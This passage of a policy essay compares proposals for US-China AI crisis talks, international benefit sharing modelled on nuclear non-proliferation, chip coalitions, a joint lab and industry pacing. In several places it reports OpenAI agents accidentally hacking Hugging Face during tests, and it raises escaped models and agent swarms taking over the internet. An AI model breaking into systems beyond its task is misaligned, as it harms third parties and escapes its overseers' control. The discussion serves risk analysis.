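These items are left out because of the four risks. The exploit would itself be a weapon, the testing methods could improve China's models, and the list of plants would expose American weaknesses. The message should also be plain text with no software attached, because neither side would want to run a program from its rival.

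Chinese military hackers would learn even from this version that the controller has a serious flaw, and they might find it before every American plant has installed the repair. The sender could wait until the manufacturer has a repair ready, but the Chinese plants would be exposed in the meantime. If the model has escaped or been stolen, immediate warning is clearly better, because secrecy no longer protects anyone. If it is still on the sealed network, a short delay is easier to defend.

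A government may also prefer to keep the discovery for itself, since an agency such as the NSA attacks networks as well as protecting them. China's agencies presumably have the same incentive. The two governments are therefore more likely to use the channel to report accidents than useful weapons. Their texts refer only to "incidents", which might not include an ability found in a laboratory.

Like the message in the table, Anthropic and OpenAI's December statement on cryptography disclosed a problem but not the methods behind it. The companies published their statement, however, so Chinese defenders could learn of the problem at the same time as everyone else.

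### Do talks give cover to a competitor?

Critics in the United States and China suspect that safety talk serves the other side. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, Trump at first dismissed fears of AI catastrophe as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, and Chinese state-backed media called Dario Amodei's warnings fearmongering meant to help the United States. Chinese commentators also said Washington had asked for the talks because it feared losing its lead, according to Asia Times (2026).

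Some evidence supports the American version of the objection. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that on 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to train their models on the output of American ones. China called the accusation groundless. Xi's main requests that month also included looser chip controls, according to Roytburg. A government that wanted to keep copying American models and get more chips could use a friendly dialogue to make both look less threatening.

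So far it has not worked. American officials kept export controls out of the September talks, and Washington tightened its chip rules the same week as the Shenzhen meeting. The United States has lost very little through the dialogue, though partly because it has agreed to very little.

Supporters argue that even talks without results produce information. Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in China who worked on export controls, said at an Asia Society event that the United States learns from talks where China is heading with AI and where it is failing. She called dialogue a matter of "self-preservation", according to Chow. Chu also mentioned learning about China's vulnerabilities in order to exploit them, which gives Chinese officials a good reason to say less. China can study the Americans in the same way. The information is still worth having if officials limit the subjects in advance,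 which Bucknall and colleagues' criteria would help them do.

*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) makes the stronger argument, that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before AI causes an emergency. After American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. An escaped AI agent could create the same kind of confusion, because an accidental break-in at a Chinese power company might look exactly like an American attack. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that an alert system would not require the two sides to trust each other first. It would need named contacts, agreed classes of incident and emergency procedures, so that each side could establish the facts before reacting.

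Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, doubts that Washington and Beijing will use their telephone line effectively. He also points out that it doesn't include companies, although they will often know about an incident first. If the 700 OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, Washington could have warned Beijing only after OpenAI had noticed the breach and reported it. California gives developers 15 days to report most critical incidents, but Beijing might need an explanation within hours.

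## How can the benefits of AI be shared without spreading its dangers?

The incident channel links two governments, and the developers' promises cover a few dozen companies. Most countries have no part in either. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) cites a United Nations finding that 118 countries belonged to none of seven recent international initiatives on AI. Only the G7 members belonged to all seven.

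The countries left out still matter to any plan for caution. Smugglers move chips through them, companies build data centres in them, and some of these countries may eventually train dangerous models of their own. Their governments have little reason to accept limits on AI unless they get something in return.

Benefit sharing means deliberately transferring AI's gains to countries that would otherwise get little, whether as money, access, computing power or skills. It can be a gift or one side of a deal. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the example of the Nagoya Protocol, which can crudely be read as paying countries for the use of their genetic resources.

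A country that receives a capable model for its hospitals can also use it in its army. Governments have dealt with the same problem in nuclear technology for more than seventy years.

### The nuclear bargain

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that the nuclear powers give uranium to an international agency, which would supply it for electricity, farming and medicine. His programme became known as Atoms for Peace. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which began work in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that countries do not divert it to weapons.

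The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, turned this arrangement into an exchange. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept the agency's inspections. In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear-armed members promised to negotiate towards disarmament. However, according to H-Diplo/ISSF (2015), a forum that reviewed later work by historians, the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to stop other countries from getting the bomb, and their motives were not noble.

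No country that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons has developed them while still a member. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea carried out its first test in 2006, three years after announcing its withdrawal. This is a good record, but peaceful nuclear aid may still have helped these four countries build weapons.

### Did peaceful aid spread the bomb?

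In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) argued that peaceful nuclear assistance contributed to the spread of nuclear weapons. He analysed more than 2,000 agreements, signed between 1950 and 2000, in which one country promised another nuclear technology, materials or knowledge for peaceful purposes. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to build a bomb, especially if they also faced a security threat. Even training scientists raised the risk. He later expanded the argument into a book, *Atomic Assistance* (2012).

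In his 2008 dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, he describes how he started from another scholar's list of agreements, then read the texts and other records to work out who was supplying what to whom. To analyse the start of weapons programmes, he used Cox regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each factor changes the chance of an event at a given time. He explains the result by arguing that a country that already has trained physicists and a reactor can build a bomb more easily, and that its scientists may become curious about explosives.

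India is the standard case. In the mid-1950s Canada agreed to help it build a research reactor, and the United States supplied the heavy water. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but the deal did not provide for international inspections. Indian scientists extracted plutonium from the used fuel and in May 1974 exploded a device that their government called peaceful. According to NTI, an American nuclear security organisation, the test prompted the United States to help set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporters. The test also contributed to a stricter American export law in 1978.

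Other scholars disputed the finding. Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) debated it with Fuhrmann in *Correspondence*. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) tested a narrower version of the claim, that countries with nuclear power stations were more likely to seek the bomb. The table gives his figures for 1954 to 2000 and the number of weapons programmes they imply. A country-year is one country observed for one year.

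| Power reactors in the country | Country-years | Chance of starting a weapons programme in a year | Programmes started |
|---|---|---|---|
| None operating | 5,606 | 0.25% | About 14 |
| At least one operating | 592 | 0.17% | About 1 |
| None operating or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20% | About 11 |
| At least one operating or under construction | 780 | 0.51% | About 4 |

By the broader measure, countries with nuclear power were more than twice as likely to start a weapons programme, but that difference is based on about four cases. Miller ran nine statistical models, most of which controlled for industry and wealth. None showed a clear link, and seven suggested a slightly lower risk. He acknowledges that any effect is hard to detect because such events are so rare.

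Fuhrmann and Miller can both be right, because they counted different things. Fuhrmann counted agreements covering training, research reactors and fuel as well as power stations. Miller left out research reactors, including the one that supplied India's plutonium. He notes that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed nuclear power agreements but never began building a power station.

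Part of the link may also exist because a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to ask for peaceful nuclear help. Fuhrmann reports in his dissertation that his result holds up when tested for this. He later found that suppliers favoured their allies and their enemies' enemies, which raises a related problem. At least the second group has enemies to worry about, and countries like these might have sought the bomb without any help.

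The safest conclusion for AI is that the risk depends on the kind of help given. Inspected power stations probably did less to spread nuclear weapons than general training and research equipment did. Much of what poorer countries want from AI is more like the training and equipment than the power stations.

### What made nuclear technology manageable

*Nuclear Energy and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Miller's policy brief for the Belfer Center, explains why a nuclear power programme can make it harder to build a bomb in secret. Reactors are large and public, so spies know where to look. A few countries export them, and most reactors need enriched uranium, which their owners usually import. Suppliers also require inspections. A government that cheats is therefore more likely to be caught, and then risks losing fuel for its power stations. Miller credits the threat of American sanctions with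 helping to keep Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan from getting the bomb.

Inspectors could also measure what they were looking for. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb. If a plant's records say it should hold 100 kilograms and inspectors can find only 90, somebody has to explain the difference. This kind of accounting does not work for model weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place.

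The quantity a buyer orders can reveal its intentions even when the item has a civilian use. According to Fuhrmann's dissertation, Iraq ordered several lithotripters in 1998. These machines break up kidney stones with a jolt of electricity, and each needs a precise electronic switch that can also detonate a nuclear weapon. Iraq asked for 120 extra switches as spare parts. Germany authorised the export of the machines, but the spare switches never arrived.

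Chips are the part of AI that suppliers can control most like nuclear fuel. A supplier can count them, compare an order with the buyer's stated needs and withhold the next delivery. Chips fall behind within a few years, so buyers who want to keep up need new ones, which gives the supplier some of the leverage that nuclear exporters had through fuel. The leverage is weaker because a buyer's existing chips keep working after deliveries stop, while a reactor can't run without fuel.

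### Money, models, chips, data and skills

Dennis and colleagues divide benefit sharing into three approaches. A country could receive the resources to develop AI, access to finished systems, or a share of the money made from those systems.

The resources that countries could share are compute, data, skilled people and information about training methods. Several governments could pool their chips, as European countries pool money for particle physics at CERN, or a single government could pay for poorer countries to use a cloud service. Each resource is less useful without the others. A country with chips but no engineers gains little, and engineers often leave. According to one 2022 figure, only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there.

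Access can mean a finished application, a connection to a developer's model or a copy of the weights. Price is one obstacle to access. In January 2025 ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month everywhere. A year's subscription therefore cost $240, at least a fifth of average annual income in a low-income country. Companies could charge less in poorer countries, as streaming services do, but customers elsewhere might disguise their location to get the lower price. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests that a joint international body could buy or build models for people the market serves badly.

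Money is the most flexible benefit, since recipients can spend it on AI, clean water or anything else. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. Promising early costs little, but shareholders may resist when the payment is due. OpenAI began with a cap on investors' returns, but was already reported to be planning to drop it when Dennis and colleagues wrote. Governments are not obviously more reliable, since only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the UN target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in aid in 2023.

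The table asks what each benefit would leave in the hands of a recipient that broke its side of a deal.

| Benefit | What the recipient gains | What it keeps if it breaks the agreement | Possible military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Whatever it chooses to buy | Payments already made | Can pay for weapons, or free other money for them |
| Access to a model through the developer's service | A strong model without the cost of building or running one | Past answers and any software the model wrote | Planning, analysis and hacking, if the developer fails to notice |
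| Published weights | A model it can run and adapt | The model, permanently | Anything the model can do, without the developer's safeguards |
| Rented computing power | The means to train and run its own models | Any models it has already trained and saved elsewhere | Military training and use, unless the provider checks the work |
| Chips delivered to the country | The same, under its own control | The chips | The same, with much less oversight |
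| Data | Models that suit local languages and needs | The data | Small for crop records, large for labelled satellite pictures |
| Skills | People who can build and adapt AI | The people, unless they emigrate | They can work for the armed forces |

Of the ways to share AI, access through a service is the easiest to withdraw, and it still offers the full ability of a frontier model. Sharing skills and model weights makes the receiving country more independent, but the supplier cannot take them back.

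A supplier can reduce the military value of the AI it gives away by limiting it to a narrow task. A program that identifies diseased cassava leaves is of little use to an army, and Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with such applications. They also want rich countries to help pay for internet connections in poorer ones. Both ideas are sensible, but neither gives a country a system that can do almost any office or research task, which is what makes frontier models so valuable.

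Some benefits may spread without a programme. By 2024 people in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's Llama models hundreds of millions of times, and the price of using leading models was falling fast. Dennis and colleagues accept that market forces could make some benefit sharing redundant. Markets will be slowest to reach people without reliable internet access, who make up about a third of the world's population.

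### The power to switch it off

Suppose a health ministry uses an American model to read chest X-rays in 2,000 clinics. The country's army then uses the ministry's account to look for flaws in a neighbour's power grid.

If the model runs on the developer's computers, every request passes through them. The developer can notice the hacking requests and block them while the clinics keep using the model, or cancel the account. The army would keep any attack software the model had already written, but it would get no more. If the ministry has a copy of the weights, the army can run another copy on its own machines, and the developer can't see or stop either copy.

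A future American government could threaten to use the same switch to turn off the clinics' X-ray service unless the country changed its vote at the United Nations or cancelled a contract with Huawei. Dennis and colleagues call this coercion, and warn that even a generous arrangement could become coercive once a country relies on it. A country that foresees this danger may prefer a weaker model that nobody can take away.

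The nuclear record gives recipients some reason to distrust suppliers. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply two Indian power reactors at Tarapur with fuel for thirty years. After India's test, the 1978 law required customers to accept inspections at all their nuclear sites, including those the United States had not supplied. India refused, the United States stopped deliveries, and France took over the supply. The United States had good reason to tighten its rules, but to India it looked as if a supplier had changed a contract halfway through.

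AI policy has changed faster. The United States gave up its worldwide limits on chip exports four months after announcing them, then imposed new licence requirements on Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries in November 2026. Companies impose limits too. In January 2025 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all excluded Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria from their services.

A supplier could make revocable access less frightening by promising a long notice period or by letting an independent panel decide whether a breach had occurred. It could also give the ministry the weights of an older, weaker model, so that the clinics could still read X-rays if the main service stopped. The army would then have that model permanently, but this may be acceptable because Chinese developers already publish strong models that the army could download for free.

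Those free models also reduce the supplier's leverage. Cutting a country off from an American service does little harm, and provides little protection, if the country can replace it within weeks. Revocable access is most useful for abilities that no open-weight model has yet, and that lead may last only months.

### What Washington, Beijing and the UN offer

The United States is mainly offering to sell its AI technology. In a July 2025 executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, President Trump told the Commerce Department to create a programme for exporting complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications. He told federal agencies to support these packages with loans and guarantees. The order's stated purpose was to "decrease international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries".

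Earlier American help was small. The Export-Import Bank, which lends to foreign buyers of American goods, authorised nearly $8 million for AI purchases between January 2020 and September 2023. In 2024 the Biden administration's Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI pledged $100 million for training and wider access. At about $30,000 per chip, $100 million would buy some 3,300 H100s, equal to 4 per cent of the estimated capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger.

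China's largest contribution is the open-weight models its developers release, which are free to download. The Chinese government also named shared benefits as a principle of its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative and promised to support AI infrastructure in poorer countries. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, likely to be based in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

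American companies have chips to sell but offer their strongest models only through services they control, while Chinese companies give away models but are short of chips. A government could combine the two offers by buying American hardware and running a Chinese model on it, which would defeat much of the purpose of the American package.

China's method is more worrying for safety because nobody can keep published weights from armies or criminals, as Meta found with Llama. American packages can include monitoring and security rules, though a buyer's armed forces could still be customers.

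In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Dennis and colleagues had suggested the Dialogue as a forum for benefit sharing. Secretary-General António Guterres has also called for a global fund for AI (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026, *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*). At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, governments, foundations and companies started Current AI, a partnership to fund AI in the public interest, with an initial $400 million.

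Private investment can be larger than any of these. In 2024 Microsoft and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, announced a $1 billion digital programme for Kenya, including a laboratory in Nairobi to support local developers. The companies presumably expect a return, so only part of the sum counts as sharing.

### Charity, influence or a debt?

Sharing AI's benefits can also be a way to gain influence. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) observe in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that rivalry between the United States and China strongly affects how those benefits reach other countries. Rivalry similarly influenced whom nuclear suppliers helped. In 2005, the Bush administration agreed to a nuclear deal with India, which had tested nuclear weapons and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Fuhrmann concludes in his dissertation that Washington made this exception because it wanted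 India's help in balancing China.

Help given out of self-interest can still be useful. A Kenyan hospital benefits from a working model whatever the donor's motive, and a donor that gains from a programme has a reason to keep paying for it. But the donor's interests can diverge from the recipient's. Strategic aid goes first to countries that are useful to the donor rather than those most in need, and it may end when the rivalry that motivated it ends.

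Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that poorer countries are owed a share of AI's benefits. They begin with two inventions. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, developed forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births, then kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business. In 1959 Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin invented the modern three-point seat belt, and the company let all other manufacturers use the design for free. The seat belt has since saved perhaps 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

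They claim that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from technologies as important as advanced AI may become. They defend this claim in five ways, partly because each has gaps that the others help to fill.

| Ground for the claim | Reasoning | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | People have a right to health, education and other essentials, and technology may be the best way to provide them | The claim ends once everyone has the essentials |
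| Doing good | Developers can do enormous good at a cost that is small by comparison | Building frontier AI is expensive, and not everyone thinks morality demands so much |
| Luck of birth | A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before the age of five as one born in a rich country | Unfairness may not oblige people who did not cause it |
| Shared knowledge | AI developers build on centuries of other people's work and on public data | It is hard to show that every person contributed |
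| Unjust economic rules | Those who profit from unfair global rules should help to repair the damage | Governments may be more responsible than companies |

The argument from shared knowledge seems especially relevant to AI. The philosopher Robert Nozick denied that people must pay for a public good they receive passively. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that AI developers do not receive public knowledge passively, because they gather it on an industrial scale and sell what they make from it. This is a good reply, but it does not establish how much the developers owe or to whom. A company could say that it repays what it owes through taxes and a free version of its chatbot.

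Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, so he is writing about his own employer's obligations. The paper leaves companies considerable freedom. Inventors may earn more than others, and a company may meet its duty by selling at prices people can afford. However, the two philosophers reject a right to keep all the benefits.

They also accept that technologies with great potential for harm, which they call dual-use in the wider sense, may require limits on sharing knowledge. Developers can then provide useful services instead. Their argument is compatible with keeping a frontier model's weights private, but it makes cutting people off harder to justify. If a poor country has a claim to benefit, a supplier may still block an army's hacking requests, but it would need a much better reason than a diplomatic quarrel to close the clinics' X-ray service.

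### What recipients ask for

Recipient countries were making this case long before AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh recount that when the United Nations drafted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, Latin American delegates championed the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". The delegates considered access to science necessary for economic development.

In 1998 Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the Indian prime minister, published an essay in *Foreign Affairs* called "Against Nuclear Apartheid", objecting to a system that allowed five countries, but no others, to keep nuclear weapons. An agreement that permanently reserved frontier AI for the United States and China would invite the same complaint.

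At the Paris summit in 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that governing AI was also about "ensuring access to all, especially in the Global South". He listed shortages there of computing power, talent, data and money. India's programme relies on open models that its developers can adapt, according to Dennis and colleagues. In April 2025, African governments meeting in Kigali proposed a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, 600 times the American pledge the previous year.

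These governments want to build and control AI as well as use it. That is the hardest request to meet safely because computing power and trained people can also serve an army. In the nuclear case, Fuhrmann found that even training scientists raised the risk of a bomb. Monitoring could reduce the danger, but it would also let a foreign supplier see the recipient's work, so a country that wants technological independence may reasonably refuse it.

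However, teaching people AI skills is less closely tied to one weapon than nuclear training is, and most trainees will work on ordinary software. Their countries are also far from the frontier of AI development. A few thousand monitored chips could support a great deal of research in Nairobi or Dhaka but would be far too few to train a frontier model. For now, suppliers can safely share modest amounts of computing power much more freely than the weights of their best models.

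Providing cables and electricity is safer still. In 2023, 37 per cent of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online, and one study of the region found that access was 47 per cent in towns but 12 per cent in the countryside. An army can also use a better network, but it probably has one already. A rural clinic without a connection cannot use any of the models that the United States and China are competing to supply.

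## Which plans combine caution with shared benefits?

Several plans try to limit AI's dangers and share its gains, often by giving countries a share of the gains if they accept the limits. They differ from export controls, which restrict who gets AI but offer nothing in return, and from benefit sharing alone, which does little to limit the dangers. The main proposals are a coalition that controls chips, a laboratory run by the United States and China, a project open to many countries, a slowdown led by the most advanced companies, and a halt to the most advanced development.

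### A coalition that controls the chips

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a bargain loosely modelled on the nuclear one. The United States and its democratic allies would start it, and most other states could join by making three commitments. They would hold their own frontier developers to common safety standards. They would share the benefits of AI, with the countries that gain most contributing to those that gain least. They would also cooperate to keep high-risk AI away from states that did not join. Payments would compensate countries for the cost of regulation, and the controls on outsiders would stop a country from profiting by ignoring the rules.

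Members would give up some control over their AI industries, including the freedom to use lax laws to attract companies. In return, poorer members could choose from cash, training, subsidised access to models, help adapting them, and computing power reserved for running them. O'Keefe wants these countries to lead the design of these benefits. Many people in the Global South think earlier programmes of this kind fell short, and China may offer help with fewer conditions.

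A central body would publish standards, and members would write them into their own laws. Its experts would inspect members, and members would review one another, as governments already do under international rules against money laundering. A country that broke the rules could be expelled and lose its supply of frontier chips and models. Enforcement would depend on chips, and the United States and its allies contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain.

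O'Keefe warns that a country might join, collect chips or model weights, and then leave with them. The benefits therefore have to be valuable to members but of limited use to a country that defects. Access through a developer's service fits best because the supplier can withdraw it.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes four institutions to build up similar leverage. The first is national regulation of the largest training runs, those above about 10²⁶ operations. Developers would at first only notify their government of a planned run, but might later need its approval to begin the run and to release the result. The second, an International AI Agency, would check that national rules met a common standard. The third, a Secure Chips Agreement, would bar countries without the agency's certificate from importing the best chips. The fourth is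 a joint project by the United States and its allies to train frontier models.

AI chips are easier to control than nuclear goods in one respect, because fewer companies are involved in making them. Belfield notes that each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. But he assumes that frontier models will keep needing much more computing power. By 2030, a single training run could use tens of millions of H100 chips and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. He accepts that the case for the institutions he proposes would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, made such large data centres unnecessary.

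The best argument for a coalition is that it could start without China's consent, among countries that already coordinate their export controls. The Biden administration's diffusion rule resembled part of this plan in offering larger chip quotas to governments that signed agreements with Washington. But it offered little beyond permission to buy chips, and India and Israel resented how it ranked them. Countries that had helped write the rules and received a share of the gains might have objected less.

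China is also the plan's main weakness. Chinese developers could carry on outside the coalition, and any country it expelled could download their models for free. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* is sceptical of compute governance, the theory behind such plans, and traces much of the current American system of export controls to that theory. Supporters can reply that Huawei will probably remain about four years behind Nvidia until 2030, so the coalition would have several years to offer China something better than isolation. O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies could join, and notes that China has shown some interest in preventing a catastrophe.

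More recent versions are less open. In June 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which calls for a coalition of the United States and its allies. According to a summary by Fudan University in Shanghai, the coalition's members would coordinate on AI risks, share supply chains and tighten chip controls. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the coalition would also deny its adversaries access. Anthropic has also described a scenario for 2028 in which democracies hold "a commanding lead" over China. A coalition that aimed for such a lead would share benefits among allies and give China more reason to race.

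### One laboratory for two rivals

Nuclear disarmament frees money for other uses, but giving up frontier AI would sacrifice its civilian benefits. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, therefore call AI disarmament a "nonstarter" and propose sharing instead. The leading country could let its rival catch up at any time by sending it a copy of its model. If both always had the same model, neither could use a better one to dominate the other.

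A promise between the United States and China to share AI models would be hard to believe, because either country could secretly develop a stronger model and hand over a weaker one. Goldstein and Salib propose a joint laboratory so good that neither country could expect to do better alone. It would merge two leading companies, perhaps OpenAI and DeepSeek, and both governments would put their AI investment into it. The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it into an American version and a Chinese one.

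The two countries would also divide inference compute, the computing power used to run models, roughly equally. Otherwise the country with more chips could run many more copies, and sharing the same model would do little to keep the two equal. Each country would give up its chance of dominating the other but would no longer have to fear being dominated. The laboratory could also take time over safety without letting a rival get ahead.

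The United States has an estimated seven to nine times as much computing power as China. If inference compute is divided in about the same ratio, an equal split would require the United States to transfer more than two-fifths of its share, and most of the chips involved belong to private companies. Selling China new chips until it caught up would be less painful, but it would reverse four years of export controls.

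Secret work is a deeper problem, because the joint laboratory could make it easier. A hidden team could build on the shared model, and researchers could bring home the methods they had learned. Goldstein and Salib welcome this exchange of ideas because it helps both countries, but it would also help a country that cheats. The two governments would find it hard to know whether their laboratory was still the best in the world, since American companies already keep their strongest models private.

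Part of the reply is that the laboratory would hold the world's largest stock of chips and employ the best researchers from both countries, so a secret rival would have to outperform it with fewer chips and less able researchers. But the plan depends on verification more than it first appears to, because the laboratory's size reassures a government only if it knows roughly how many chips the other has kept back. At present, neither government could find that out with much precision.

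The plan does not limit military use. Both armies would have the same model, which might preserve the balance between them but would not reassure Taiwan or India. The plan also offers nothing to other countries, and it is unlikely under current politics, given that American agencies recently accused DeepSeek of copying American models. A joint laboratory that developed only verification tools would be much easier to set up, but it would not give either side the shared model that is supposed to end the race.

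### A project open to many countries

*International Institutions for Advanced AI*, whose contributors included researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, describes a broader partnership called the Frontier AI Collaborative. Governments and companies would pool money to buy, fund or build advanced models and make them available to members. Its precedents include Gavi, an alliance that negotiates bulk purchases of vaccines for poor countries, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's fuel bank, which keeps reactor fuel in reserve for countries that cannot get it elsewhere.

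In its more ambitious form, the Collaborative would offer countries access to safe AI if they accepted stricter regulation or limits on military AI. Such a direct exchange of civilian benefits for military restraint is unusual among these plans. The Collaborative could also use its models to repair flaws in power grids and other infrastructure, or to detect disinformation. If a neutral group of states had strong AI, falling behind the United States or China would be less dangerous for everyone else.

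A separate governance organisation could set standards and perhaps monitor compliance. Members might refuse to import AI from countries the organisation had not certified, much as governments close their airspace to flights from countries without international safety certification.

The Collaborative also suits the health ministry that worries about an American supplier switching off its X-ray service. If many governments ran the service together, no single government could cut off the clinics over a United Nations vote. The Collaborative could still block an army that used the ministry's account to attack a power grid.

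However, the Collaborative would have to spread powerful AI to be useful, which could also spread the danger. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* suggests tightly securing the weights and, if necessary, excluding states likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends. But that rule, strictly applied, would exclude the United States and China, whose money, chips and expertise the project would badly need.

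A more practical reply is to keep the model weights in one guarded place and let members use the models through a monitored service. Members would then have to let an international body see some of what their ministries and companies were doing. Even so, according to the paper, it is unclear whether such a project could be both powerful enough to matter and safe enough to share. The paper also casts doubt on whether the Collaborative would help poor countries more than other development programmes, since many of these countries lack the necessary education and infrastructure.

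Cost has become a bigger obstacle since 2023. Belfield expects that staying at the frontier until 2030 would take hundreds of billions of dollars. Current AI, the public-interest partnership launched in Paris, started with $400 million, so even $100 billion would be 250 times as much.

Belfield proposes a narrower joint project. The United States, its allies and AI companies would begin with a pilot, invest more if it worked, and eventually absorb competing projects. Agreements with adversaries would come last. Belfield thinks this could be more legitimate and secure than leaving frontier AI to large companies or to one state. Limiting the membership makes the project easier to finance and run, but China would have little reason to regard it as neutral.

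### Slowing down from the front

The companies that are ahead could also slow down. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Fortune (2026) explains that they wanted the government involved because a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to less careful rivals. The laboratories therefore want neutral rules that apply to everyone at once, and a way to check that the others have slowed.

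The letter followed OpenAI's accidental hacking of Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the incident to its own tests.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the Hugging Face attack. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

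Amodei wants companies to keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and he wants outsiders to confirm that they have. He thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He argues that even an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps. First, each company would give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, similar to the access some bank supervisors have inside banks. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its competitors did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes such coordination difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify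 compliance.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Under this legislation, the government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

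Developers would give up speed, some secrecy and probably revenue, but would know their competitors were waiting too. The plan does less for other countries. None of the five principles concerns military use or requires anyone to share AI's gains with poorer countries. Amodei expects AI to cure diseases and speed up growth, but under this plan these benefits would spread mainly through the market.

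*‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind, along with Microsoft's Satya Nadella, publicly agreed with the essay on the day it appeared in September. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had dissented two days earlier, and neither Washington nor Beijing took up the idea. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) records that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI had already written that no laboratory could keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss the subject in their September talks.

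The November proposals were less popular. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that they were poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was trying to get the government to write rules in its favour.

Anthropic's commercial position makes the charge plausible. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that the company was winning the race it wanted to slow and preparing to sell shares to the public. According to Scientific American, Anthropic made an earlier slowdown proposal days after confidentially filing for the share sale. Karpf agrees that commercial competition is dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself.

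The charge fits some rules better than others. Audits and risk assessments could favour Anthropic, because a large company can afford them more easily than a small one. The waiting period would probably hurt the leader most, since it would delay the use of the strongest models while competitors catch up. Amodei is also asking Congress to set the rules, which partly answers Karpf. Parekh recalls that the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June, which shows that it can restrain the company.

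### What pacing asks of China

Amodei wants the United States to work with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He rejects a pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. China would therefore be agreeing to slow down while still behind.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that China will not accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten China with "throttling", and to drop that threat in exchange for a deal in which both sides slow down. The threat might persuade China to negotiate, but it would not by itself make second place more attractive.

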